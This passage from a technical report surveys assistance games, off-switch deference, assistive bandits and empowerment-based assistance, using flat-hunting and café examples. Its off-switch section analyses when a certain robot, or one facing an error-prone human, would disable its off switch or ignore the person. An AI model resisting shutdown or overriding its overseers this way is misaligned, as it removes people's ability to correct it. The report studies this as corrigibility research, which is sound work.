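| 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Deferring loses its advantage at *e* = 0.4, which is also the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the person or the assistant should decide, whichever is less likely to be wrong. This matches the earlier finding that a hunch is worth following only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

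The threshold changes when the stakes are unequal. If a user who dislikes lively streets would lose only 1, taking the flat is worth 1.4, and the assistant should defer only if *e* is below about 0.18. If they would lose 10, the assistant should not take the flat unasked, and deferring is better than turning the flat down as long as *e* is below about 0.31.

Wängberg and colleagues allow the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities. Let *g* be the chance that the user refuses a flat they would have liked, and *f* the chance that they accept one they will dislike. Deferring is worth 1.8(1 − *g*) − 1.2*f*. A user who thoughtlessly approves everything has *g* = 0 and *f* = 1, so deferring is worth 0.6, the same as acting alone. Apart from the interruption, deferring can be worse than acting alone only if the user sometimes refuses flats they would have liked. People who are still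 discovering their tastes may be especially prone to such refusals, since the fruit shoppers' guesses about fruit they had not tried were too low on average.

The original off-switch paper uses a different model of error, in which the person allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. Under this formula, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With β = 3, they choose wrongly 27% of the time when the action is worth 3 or −3, but less than 2% of the time when it is worth 12 or −12. This is a reasonable model of someone who knows their taste but answers carelessly. But higher stakes do not make a user who has never lived above a bar more likely to answer correctly.

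If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person is more likely to allow better actions. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. If the person's answer has no connection with *U*, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. In the earlier example, a user who answers by tossing a coin overrules the assistant half the time and lowers the value by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

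An assistant will defer to someone who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about what they want. If it is certain the flat is worth 3, it can get 3 by taking it and only 3(1 − *e*) by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the same point for a robot that learns about a person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable its off switch. Sometimes a robot should ignore the person anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

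### An assistant's policy as a menu

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who play many short rounds. In each round, the person observes θ and acts, and the assistant then responds to that action. The assistant's policy assigns one response to everything the person might do. The paper represents the policy as the set *S* of action pairs (*a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>) that it makes available. A person with taste θ picks the best pair, so the policy is worth

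*V*<sub>θ</sub>(*S*) = max<sub>(*a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>) ∈ *S*</sub> *r*(*a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>; θ)

If each taste has probability *p*(θ), the average value is

Σ<sub>θ</sub> *p*(θ) · max<sub>(*a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>) ∈ *S*</sub> *r*(*a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>; θ)

This is the formula in Kreps's theorem. The action pairs are the options, the policy is the menu, and *p*(θ) times *r* takes the place of *U*. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not mention Kreps, menus or option value, so the comparison is this report's own.

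Unlike Kreps's menus, which can contain any options, a policy can include only one response to each user action. The number of things a user can say therefore limits how many options the assistant can keep open. Suppose a user prefers the centre with probability 0.5, the suburb with probability 0.3 and the coast with probability 0.2, and that their preferred area is worth 10 to them and any other area is worth 4.

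| Answers the assistant can distinguish | Areas it can make available | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One (it ignores the user) | Centre | 7.0 |
| Two, such as yes and no | Centre, suburb | 8.8 |
| Three | Centre, suburb, coast | 10 |

An assistant that asks one yes-or-no question and then signs a lease elsewhere has ruled out the coast, even if the coast was on its list of options. The pairs also matter because the user's actions can take effort, so a policy that responds to a sentence is more useful than one that responds only to a completed questionnaire.

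The third answer adds less than the second (1.2 compared with 1.8). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a general version of this property, called submodularity. Under submodularity, a new pair adds no more value to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Kreps's redundancy axiom follows, because an option that adds nothing to one menu also adds nothing to a larger menu that includes the first.

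The link also shows that the game assumes the user knows θ when they act, since the maximum in the formula represents such a user. Someone who chooses on a hunch gets less from the same menu, even though the assistant has kept every option available.

### Why the best policy can be hard to find

Choosing the best policy can be difficult even with full knowledge of how common each taste is. Suppose there are six equally likely types of user, and each flat on the market suits some of them:

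- flat A suits types 1, 2, 3 and 4
- flat B suits types 1, 2 and 5
- flat C suits types 3, 4 and 6

An assistant that can offer only one flat should choose A. If it can offer two, A with either B or C suits five types, but B and C together suit all six. So the best pair leaves out the best single flat, and the assistant can't always build a good menu by starting with the likeliest option and adding to it.

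Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that any such problem can be rewritten as an assistance game in which each possible message from the person allows one more choice. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible coverage is computationally intractable. The same limit therefore applies to assistance games, unless the widely believed conjecture that RP differs from NP is false.

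This is a limit on what a fast method can guarantee in the worst case, but many games are easy. With 40 flats and a shortlist of five, there are 658,008 possible shortlists, which a computer can check one by one. The limit matters more for an assistant that has to choose among thousands of responses for thousands of kinds of user.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

In the repeated game, the assistant begins without knowing what the person's actions mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure how much the pair lose while they learn. With α = 1 − 1/*e*, their assistance regret after *T* rounds is

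α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the pair earned)

Regret grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup> with one pair of learning methods and roughly as √*T* with another pair, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving that average takes 16 times as many rounds with the first pair and 4 times as many with the second. No method can improve on √*T* by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

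The proof separates regret into what a single planner controlling both players would lose while learning, and what the assistant loses while catching up each time the person changes strategy. The person should therefore change strategy rarely, while the assistant should adapt quickly. To reach the faster rate, the two agree on a code beforehand. The person spends several rounds sending a signal and spelling out the assistant's new policy whenever they change strategy.

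The method requires the person to calculate a good policy for both players and then carry out their own half. No one who wants help finding a flat will do this. The bounds show that cooperation is learnable in principle, but they don't predict how quickly an assistant will come to understand an ordinary user.

The person's preferences can change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect them. For example, a user could want quiet on weekdays and company at weekends, or a different area every year.

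Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why they need this condition. Suppose there are three tastes, the person can send only two messages, and the pair score one point each time the assistant identifies the taste correctly. In hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time, because it can ignore the rarest taste. But an opponent who watches the game can always pick a next taste that the pair will identify with probability at most one half. On average, the pair therefore score at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code, however long they play.

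People don't change their tastes to defeat the assistant, and a tenant who grows fond of their street makes its job easier. The result therefore doesn't rule out helping people whose tastes respond to experience, but any guarantee for them needs an assumption about how their tastes respond. Regret would also be a poor measure for such people because it scores each round by the person's taste at the time, so an assistant that made its user easier to please could have low regret.

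### Solving a large game

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* tests a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup>, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each incorrect block.

A standard learning method failed at this because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests moves and estimates their long-term value. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

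The researchers compared the result with two assistants trained to imitate people. One predicted what a person building alone would do next, and the other had further training on records of an expert human assistant. Each assistant worked with the same simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
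| Predicts the person's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| *AssistanceZero* | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with *AssistanceZero* than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

The assistant could be useful before it knew the whole plan. Digging a foundation, for example, requires little knowledge of the finished house, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This was helpful because the player had the plan in front of them, so a broken block meant a mistake. But a user who cancels one viewing in the suburb may only be tired, and in that case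 an assistant would be wrong to cancel the rest.

The paper suggests training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions. One model would play a user with a written description of a task, and another would judge from the description whether the assistant had completed it. This training would reward clarifying questions, because the assistant could not see the description. It would also teach the assistant to expect users who can answer those questions, since the simulated user starts with a full account of what they want.

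### Reading one action as a message

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which the assistant can learn the person's goal from a single action. In its example, a person and a robot each have one block left to add to a small tower. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns probability *b* to the person wanting the first shape.

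Suppose the person puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the first shape has to do this, while someone who wants the second could start with either block and does this half the time. A robot that reasons this way raises its probability for the first shape to

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* was 0.25, the robot now assigns the first shape a probability of 0.4. It still rates the second shape as more likely, so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong thing. If the person had started on top instead, that would have ruled out the first shape immediately. So whenever *b* is below one third, a person who wants the first shape has no way to get it.

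Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person has thought about how their action will look. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt. So when the person puts the block at the side, the robot becomes certain that they want the first shape. The method works when every goal has its own signal and sending the signal has no downside for the person. In such games, it gives the best possible result, and its computation time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

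The authors tested the method by calculation on the two shapes, assuming a person who reasons as the robot expects. Suppose instead that a quarter of users need to live in the centre, and the rest would be happy in either the centre or the suburb and name one at random. Then 60% of those who ask for the centre would also be happy in the suburb. An assistant using this method would be certain that all of them need the centre, and would stop looking for cheaper flats elsewhere.

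Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the criticism that such methods rely too heavily on how people behave. They reply that a robot which responds strongly to small cues gives the person more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is a good reason to use the method with someone who has a goal to convey. A user who asks to see a flat in the centre just to find out what it is like has no such goal yet, and an assistant using this method would treat their first experiment as a final decision.

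### Users who are still learning

In both *AssistanceZero* and the one-round method, the user knows the goal from the start and only the assistant has to learn about it, so neither models a user who is still learning what they want. Researchers have relaxed other assumptions of assistance games. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) lists versions for people of limited rationality and for assistants whose actions interfere with what they learn about the person.

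Limited rationality is different from not yet knowing what one likes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from a model in which the person has a definite utility function and their choices are subject to independent random noise. If a user's errors are independent and each answer is wrong with probability 0.3, the assistant can ask eleven times and follow the majority, which will be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the user has a mistaken idea of what living above a bar is like, they may give the same wrong answer eleven times, and an assistant that treated those answers as independent evidence would become almost certain that the wrong answer was right.

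If a user's taste is unformed, there may be no θ to draw at the start of the game. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. An assistance game can represent only the first. If the assistant's question leads the user to form a preference, that preference is modeled as one they had all along.

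An assistant that applied the off-switch calculation literally would also serve learners badly. Once *e* exceeded 0.4, it would take the flat without asking, because the robot in the calculation has only three moves and none of them makes the person better informed. Suppose the user has no idea whether they would like a lively street, so that *e* is 0.5. Taking the flat is then worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.3. If the user could find out by spending a few nights above a bar, a stay followed by a question would be worth 1.8 minus the cost of the stay, which makes it the best move if that cost is below 1.2.

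## Assisting a person who is still learning

In the last example, the assistant could arrange for the user to spend a few nights above a bar before it asked about lively streets. Assistance games leave out such trials because they assume the user already knows the goal. Chan and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2019, in what appears to be the first formal model of an assistant that acts for someone still learning what they like.

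### Requests without rewards

In each round of their model, the assistive bandit, the user asks for an option and the assistant decides whether to take that one or another, without ever seeing how good the results are. (A bandit, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards nobody knows at the start.)

Let μ* be the average reward of the best option and μ(*a<sub>t</sub>*) that of the option taken in round *t*. The pair try to minimise their regret, which after *T* rounds is

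Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (μ* − μ(*a<sub>t</sub>*))

Suppose the assistant orders the user's lunch. A meal from the regular café is always worth 0.5 to them. A meal from a new café is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest, so it is worth 0.8 on average. Every lunch from the regular café therefore adds 0.3 to the regret.

It is easy to help a user who already knows that they prefer the new café. Say they ask for it 80% of the time and ask for the regular one by mistake on the other days. The assistant can order from whichever café they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret is then at most

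Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (μ* − μ<sub>*i*</sub>) / (√*f** − √*f<sub>i</sub>*)²

where *f** is how often the user asks for the best option and *f<sub>i</sub>* how often they ask for each other option *i*. Here the limit is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, however many lunches they eat.

Regret has no such limit if the user has to learn. An assistant that sees only the user's requests has less information than someone who sees every reward, and even that person's regret would grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, because they would have to keep checking options that had looked worse.

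### How copying locks in a mistake

Copying the most frequent request can go badly wrong with a learner. Suppose the user is greedy, meaning they always ask for the café with the best average so far. They try the new café once, and there is a 20% chance that it has a bad day and scores 0. If so, they ask for the regular café from then on. By the third lunch, the regular café is also their most frequent request, so the assistant orders from it every day. The pair lose 0.3 a lunch for ever, and neither will see evidence that could correct the mistake.

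A strictly greedy user would have made this mistake without the assistant, but the assistant does more harm to a less consistent user. Someone who picks a café at random one day in ten will ask for the new one on about 5 of the next 100 days. Two good lunches there would raise the new café's average to 2/3, and the user would switch. A copying assistant treats those requests as slips and orders from the regular café, so it blocks the only experiments the user makes.

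Chan and colleagues also describe an assistant that avoids the trap. It works for any user who asks for the option with the best average more often than for any other. On most days, the assistant follows the user's most frequent request, but it also keeps trying every option, less and less often. For example, it could order from the new café on days 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, which is about a tenth of the first 100 lunches but only about a hundredth of the first 10,000. The user finds out how good the café is and starts asking for it, the assistant eventually follows, and average regret per lunch falls towards zero.

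This guarantee holds only in the long run. If the user asked for the regular café 200 times before changing their mind, they must ask for the new one about 200 times before it leads the count. An assistant that gave more weight to recent requests would adapt sooner. The schedule also keeps sending users to cafés they have tried many times and have good reason to dislike.

### Requests as signals

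A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Suppose the regular café also varies and is good on half of its days. The user follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, asking for the same café again after a good lunch and for the other after a bad one. Without the assistant, they would spend two sevenths of their lunches at the regular café and lose about 0.086 per lunch indefinitely, because they never learn to ignore a single bad day.

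But the assistant can infer every reward from their requests, because they ask for the same café again after a good lunch and for the other one after a bad lunch. By treating each request as a report on the last lunch rather than an instruction for the next, the assistant can follow the best possible learning strategy. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and the assistant together can then do as well as someone who sees the rewards directly.

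The amount of information in the requests also limits how well any assistant can do. If each of *N* options is equally likely to be the best, an assistant that picks the wrong one with probability at most *p* must have received at least

(1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> *N* − 1

bits of information about which is best. One bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. An assistant that wants to pick the best of 64 neighbourhoods 90% of the time therefore needs at least 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 bits, or five such answers. The user cannot pass on more than their own experience has taught them, so someone new to the city needs trials first.

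Later work found that some errors of judgement have a similar advantage. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who knew what they wanted but pursued it badly. For example, a far-sighted driver stays in the same lane whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, revealing that preference. An observer who understood the error often learned more from such people than from perfectly rational ones. But an observer who took them for rational people making random slips could do worse than one who ignored their behaviour.

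### What the simulations found

Chan and colleagues tested their results on simulated users who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, with its own fixed probability of giving 1. The researchers trained a separate neural network to assist each kind of learner, then tested it on the other kinds. They also trained one for a user who already knows the best option and only fails to choose it by accident. The table shows how much each assistant added to the user's total reward. Someone who chose the best option every time would average a total of 40.

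| How the user learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the user already knows | Assistant assumes epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy: best average so far, with a random pick one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
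| Upper credible limit: favours options that might prove very good | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index: close to optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

For the epsilon-greedy learner, the difference between using the right model and assuming that users already know their preferences is about 6 points, or 15% of the best possible total. For four of the five learners, that assumption was worse than no help. The Gittins learner had little to gain from any assistant, and the researchers attribute its small loss under the right model to imperfect training.

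An assistant that models the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. The epsilon-greedy user lost 2.18 when the assistant assumed they were a Thompson sampler. However, the assistant trained on epsilon-greedy users helped all four of the learners with room to improve. This is some reason for a designer who does not know how a user learns to assume a simple learner rather than a fully informed one.

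In another version of the game, the assistant moves first in each round and either picks an option itself or lets the user pick. The trained assistant first spread its choices across the options, so that the user could find out what each was like. It then let the user choose, watched what they picked, and took the option they seemed to like best. The assistant trained for a user who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage. In housing, the same pattern would mean booking short stays in several areas, letting the user choose freely for a while, and only then signing a lease. Deferring to the user is most useful in the middle stage, once they have some experience of the options.

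The simulations also supported the limit on information. Across 12 versions of the learners, the pair's final regret tended to be lower when the first five requests revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who behaved less randomly were easier to help. Several of the 12 versions were variants of the same two strategies, though, so they are not 12 independent tests.

Correcting a user's supposed errors does not always help them. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) paired a risk-averse user with an assistant that had an exact model of the user's risk aversion. When the riskier option was better, assistance raised the average total from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. When the safer option was better, assistance lowered the total from 161.4 to 159.2,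 because the user's caution had been helping them.

### Users who can refuse

The user in the assistive bandit cannot stop the assistant from replacing what they asked for. In the model, a disappointing lunch gives a low reward, but being overruled carries no penalty of its own. In the win-stay, lose-shift example, the assistant ends up ordering from the new café every day, even though the user asks for the other one after each bad lunch, which happens one day in five. Assistance raises the average reward by about 0.086 per lunch. If the annoyance of each refusal lowered the reward by more than 0.43, the user would be better off without the assistant.

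A right to refuse would also bring back the lock-in. A greedy user whose first lunch at the new café was bad would refuse every scheduled trial there, because the café's average is still 0. But the right to refuse also protects the user. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes that an assistant that acts in someone's place must be more cautious than one that only advises, because the person cannot step in to prevent a bad decision.

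*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a recommendation system whose user can refuse recommendations. The user learns only from the recommendations they accept and never tells the system how good those were. This user is more open-minded than the greedy user, because they keep a range of plausible values for each option and refuse an option only if its whole range lies below another's. After one bad lunch at a café, the range would still be wide, so they would probably try the café again.

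Yao and colleagues' method starts by repeating each recommendation until the user refuses it. This lets the user gain experience while sparing them options they already think are poor. Once they have accepted enough recommendations for their judgement to be reliable, the system drops each option the first time they refuse it.

Such a system can find the user's best option, but slowly. Halving its chance of error takes about twice as many recommendations (for a user with a typical willingness to explore), whereas a system that could observe the rewards would need only a fixed number more. In simulations with five options and a permitted 10% chance of error, the method took 737 recommendations on average, which is feasible for a music service but not for a housing assistant. The user refused 1.4% of the recommendations, and the system found the best option every time. Recommending each option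 equally often, for the same total number of recommendations, led to 27.6% refusals and found the best option only 57% of the time.

A follow-up, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), models a user who chooses between two recommendations at a time and can learn about an item from similar ones. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) studies a platform whose unhappy users may leave while it is still learning about them, and *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (2022) proposes experimenting more when the user is less likely to leave. An assistant could likewise suggest an unfamiliar area after a run of good viewings instead of after three bad ones.

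Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users, but *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested 52 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants chose among six slot machines 30 times. Each time, they stated a choice, saw a program's suggestion and then made their final decision. They switched to the suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once a game, but the suggestions still affected what they did later. People took 5.4 rounds on average to choose what the best program would have suggested when they couldn't see its suggestions, and fewer than two when they could.

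People and that program did better together than either did alone. But a program that was good by itself was not always a good partner. One of the other programs lost 13 points more than a standard method when playing alone, yet people did about equally well with either. Participants tended to do best with a program that explored in the way they did. The rewards were points that counted towards a bonus, so the study shows how people learn about payoffs, not about their own tastes. But it suggests that an assistant should not judge a suggestion only by whether the user takes it at once, since a user who turns down a viewing in the suburb may ask for one a week later.

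### What an assistant can learn by watching

Some follow-up papers study an assistant that only observes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, what such an assistant can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning, such as a viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. The assistant can then guess that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assistant's total error exceeds the learner's total regret by at most 1.

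This depends on the learner eventually finding the best option. A user who has given up on the new café after one bad lunch won't do so, and an assistant that relies on their latest choice will lose 0.3 per lunch, just as the user does.

A user who has learned what they like may still reveal only their favourite option. Someone who always chooses the centre might like the suburb equally well or detest it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can tell these cases apart in general. An assistant needs to tell them apart to decide how much an exit clause is worth. It can infer the strength of a preference if the user sometimes chooses other options and chooses worse ones less often. Under one common formula, a user who picks the centre nine times as often as the suburb values it more by (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β, where a higher β means that they choose more consistently. The assistant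 has to know β to calculate this difference.

Some learners misjudge their own experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user with confirmation bias, who tends to remember a bad outcome as good if they expected it to be good. Such a user can stay with a worse option forever, the opposite mistake from giving up on a good café after one bad lunch.

An observer may be unable to detect a simpler bias that does not depend on expectations. Suppose a café is good half the time, but the user remembers 40% of its bad lunches as good. They will behave exactly like an unbiased user of a café that is good 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from their behavior. By contrast, Biechy and colleagues show that an assistant can detect confirmation bias by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user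 will give up on it, whereas a user with confirmation bias will keep choosing it.

Spoiling someone's lunches to test their judgement would be hard to justify, at least without their consent. With tastes, it also isn't clear that the user is making a mistake. If they remember the lunch as good and are happy to have it again, the assistant has no obvious reason to prefer some other measure of how good it was. The assistive bandit, like the assistance game, would also treat a taste created by the assistant's trials as one the user had all along.

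In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023), a robot plans around how a person learns, but the person is learning to operate the robot, not learning what they like.

### What exit costs would change

Every choice in the assistive bandit lasts for one round, and the pair can switch for free. That is realistic for lunch but not for a lease. Suppose a home in the centre is worth 0.5 a month to a user, and one in the suburb is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.2. Five months in the suburb would show them which, and leaving either home has an exit cost of *f*. If the user has *n* months left in the city, including the trial, the two cases compare with staying in the centre as follows:

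- if they like the suburb: 0.3*n* − *f*
- if they do not, and move back: −1.5 − 2*f*

The trial gains 0.15*n* − 0.75 − 1.5*f* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *n* is above 5 + 10*f*. If moving is free, the user should try the suburb if they are staying for more than five months. With an exit cost of 1, they would need to stay for more than 15 months, and with an exit cost of 3, more than 35.

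Scheduled trials would keep their long-run guarantee under moderate exit costs, because the trials become so rare that their cost per round still shrinks to zero. A prohibitive exit cost would break the guarantee, because one wrong commitment would be permanent, as in the lock-in. The assistant would then have to run its trials before the binding choice, starting with the options that are easiest to leave.

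Exit costs would also make the user's behaviour less informative. A tenant who would gain 1 by moving but has to pay 2 to leave will stay, and an assistant that watches only their moves will conclude that they are content. In the assistive bandit, the user loses nothing by making a request, even when the assistant declines it, which is why win-stay, lose-shift works so well. An assistant can still learn what the tenant prefers by asking each month, "Would you move if it cost nothing?"

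None of these models combines a user who is still learning their own tastes, an assistant that acts for them, and a penalty to the user for undoing what the assistant did. Models of abandonment include a lasting loss, but the platform bears it when a user leaves. Biechy and colleagues penalize each intervention, but the user can still switch freely. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, a provider chooses what a consumer experiences while she learns her tastes, but trying something never commits her to having it again.

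## Keeping options open without knowing the goal

The assistants described so far either start with an estimate of what the user wants or build one from the user's requests. Neither is possible if the user arrives tomorrow, has never mentioned areas, and resembles nobody in the assistant's records. The assistant cannot calculate the 7.6 for a lease in the centre, but it might still protect the user's flexibility. To do so, it needs a measure of flexibility that does not depend on the user's tastes.

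### Counting the options

The simplest measure is the number of options on the menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms allow no other. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states them as follows, where *A* ≿ *B* now means that menu *A* gives at least as much freedom as menu *B*:

- All menus with one option give the same freedom: {*x*} ~ {*y*}.
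- Two options give more freedom than one: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change their order: *A* ≿ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*z*} ≿ *B* ∪ {*z*}.

The first and third axioms imply that swapping one option for another doesn't change the amount of freedom, so menus of equal size always offer the same freedom. The second and third imply that a longer menu offers more freedom than a shorter one.

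The standard objection is that near-identical options add little freedom. By the first axiom, a menu with only flat 3A offers as much freedom as a menu with only a house in the suburb. If flat 3B, which is just like 3A, is added to both menus, the third axiom implies that two matching flats give as much freedom as a flat and a house. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) criticises the third axiom in *Freedom of choice* and quotes Pattanaik and Xu's admission that their framework contains no information about similarity.

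One repair, which Klemisch-Ahlert explored, describes options by measurable features and counts a new option as adding freedom only if it extends the range of those features. But under this measure, a flat with a rent and commute halfway between those of two others adds nothing, even if many people would like it best. Another repair, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups, so ten matching flats count as one. Someone still has to decide which flats are similar, and a flat judged just different enough to form its own group adds as much as a cottage by the sea.

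### Empowerment

Artificial-intelligence researchers arrived at a related measure from the study of organisms and robots. Empowerment is how far a person's actions can influence future states of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism. For a person in state *s*, it is

𝓔(*s*) = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

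Here *A* is the person's sequence of actions, *S*′ is the state that follows, and *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about that state. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions at random, to measure the person's influence rather than predict their behaviour. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. A choice between two areas therefore gives 1 bit of empowerment. If a housing office ignored the person's application and allocated areas by lot, empowerment would be 0, even though the form would still list two options.

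Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this into a method of assistance. Their assistant maximises

*R*<sub>original</sub> + *c* × 𝓔<sub>human</sub>

where the first term covers general aims such as avoiding collisions and *c* sets the weight on the person's empowerment. In their illustration, a robot controls four doors and does not know where a person wants to go. Opening two of them increases the person's empowerment. The third is too small for the person, and the fourth leads to the same place as one already open, so neither adds anything.

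Du and colleagues compared this method with goal inference in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks trapped a person whom the assistant could free. These are the results when the person started in the middle, over 100 trials:

| What the assistant assumes about the goal | Person reached it | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| One of two squares, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| One of two squares, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
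| Any square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Nothing (maximises empowerment) | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information. An assistant that guesses that a user wants the centre and lets the last suburban listing lapse could get stuck in the same way. But when the list of goals was short and correct, inference was just as reliable and almost twice as fast.

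Empowerment is hard to compute exactly outside small grids, so when Du and colleagues tested the method with people landing a simulated spacecraft, they used the variety of reachable end states as a substitute. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead trains the assistant to estimate from experience how much the person's actions affect what happens later.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They trained a model to complete text only as far as another model could predict it, which leaves the less obvious decisions to the programmer. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Participants also accepted more of its suggestions (8.1% compared with 6.2%). Its suggestions were about half as long,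 so brevity may explain some of the preference, but in simulations it also led to more correct programs than an assistant with a tighter cap. A housing assistant could similarly fill in the forms and gather references, then leave the choice of area to the user. But a choice that is predictable for most people may still be a real decision for an unusual user.

### Influence that serves no goal

Empowerment counts useful and useless influence equally. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an example with four goals, seven switches and three time steps. If the assistant makes the switches work but blocks every goal, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If the assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach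 any goal, there are only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment over histories would therefore make the switches work and block the goals. In a housing search, it might give the user many ways to rearrange the listings but never send an application.

Swapping the outcomes of two actions doesn't change the measure either. If the button for the centre applied for a home in the suburb and vice versa, the user would still have 1 bit, but a user who didn't know about the swap would get the wrong area every time.

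Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by the goals a person could reach. For each possible goal *g*, the assistant estimates *C<sub>g</sub>*, the probability that the person would attain it if they were pursuing it. A discount factor γ<sub>h</sub> reduces *C<sub>g</sub>* for every step of delay. The person's power is

*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C<sub>g</sub>*<sup>ζ</sup>

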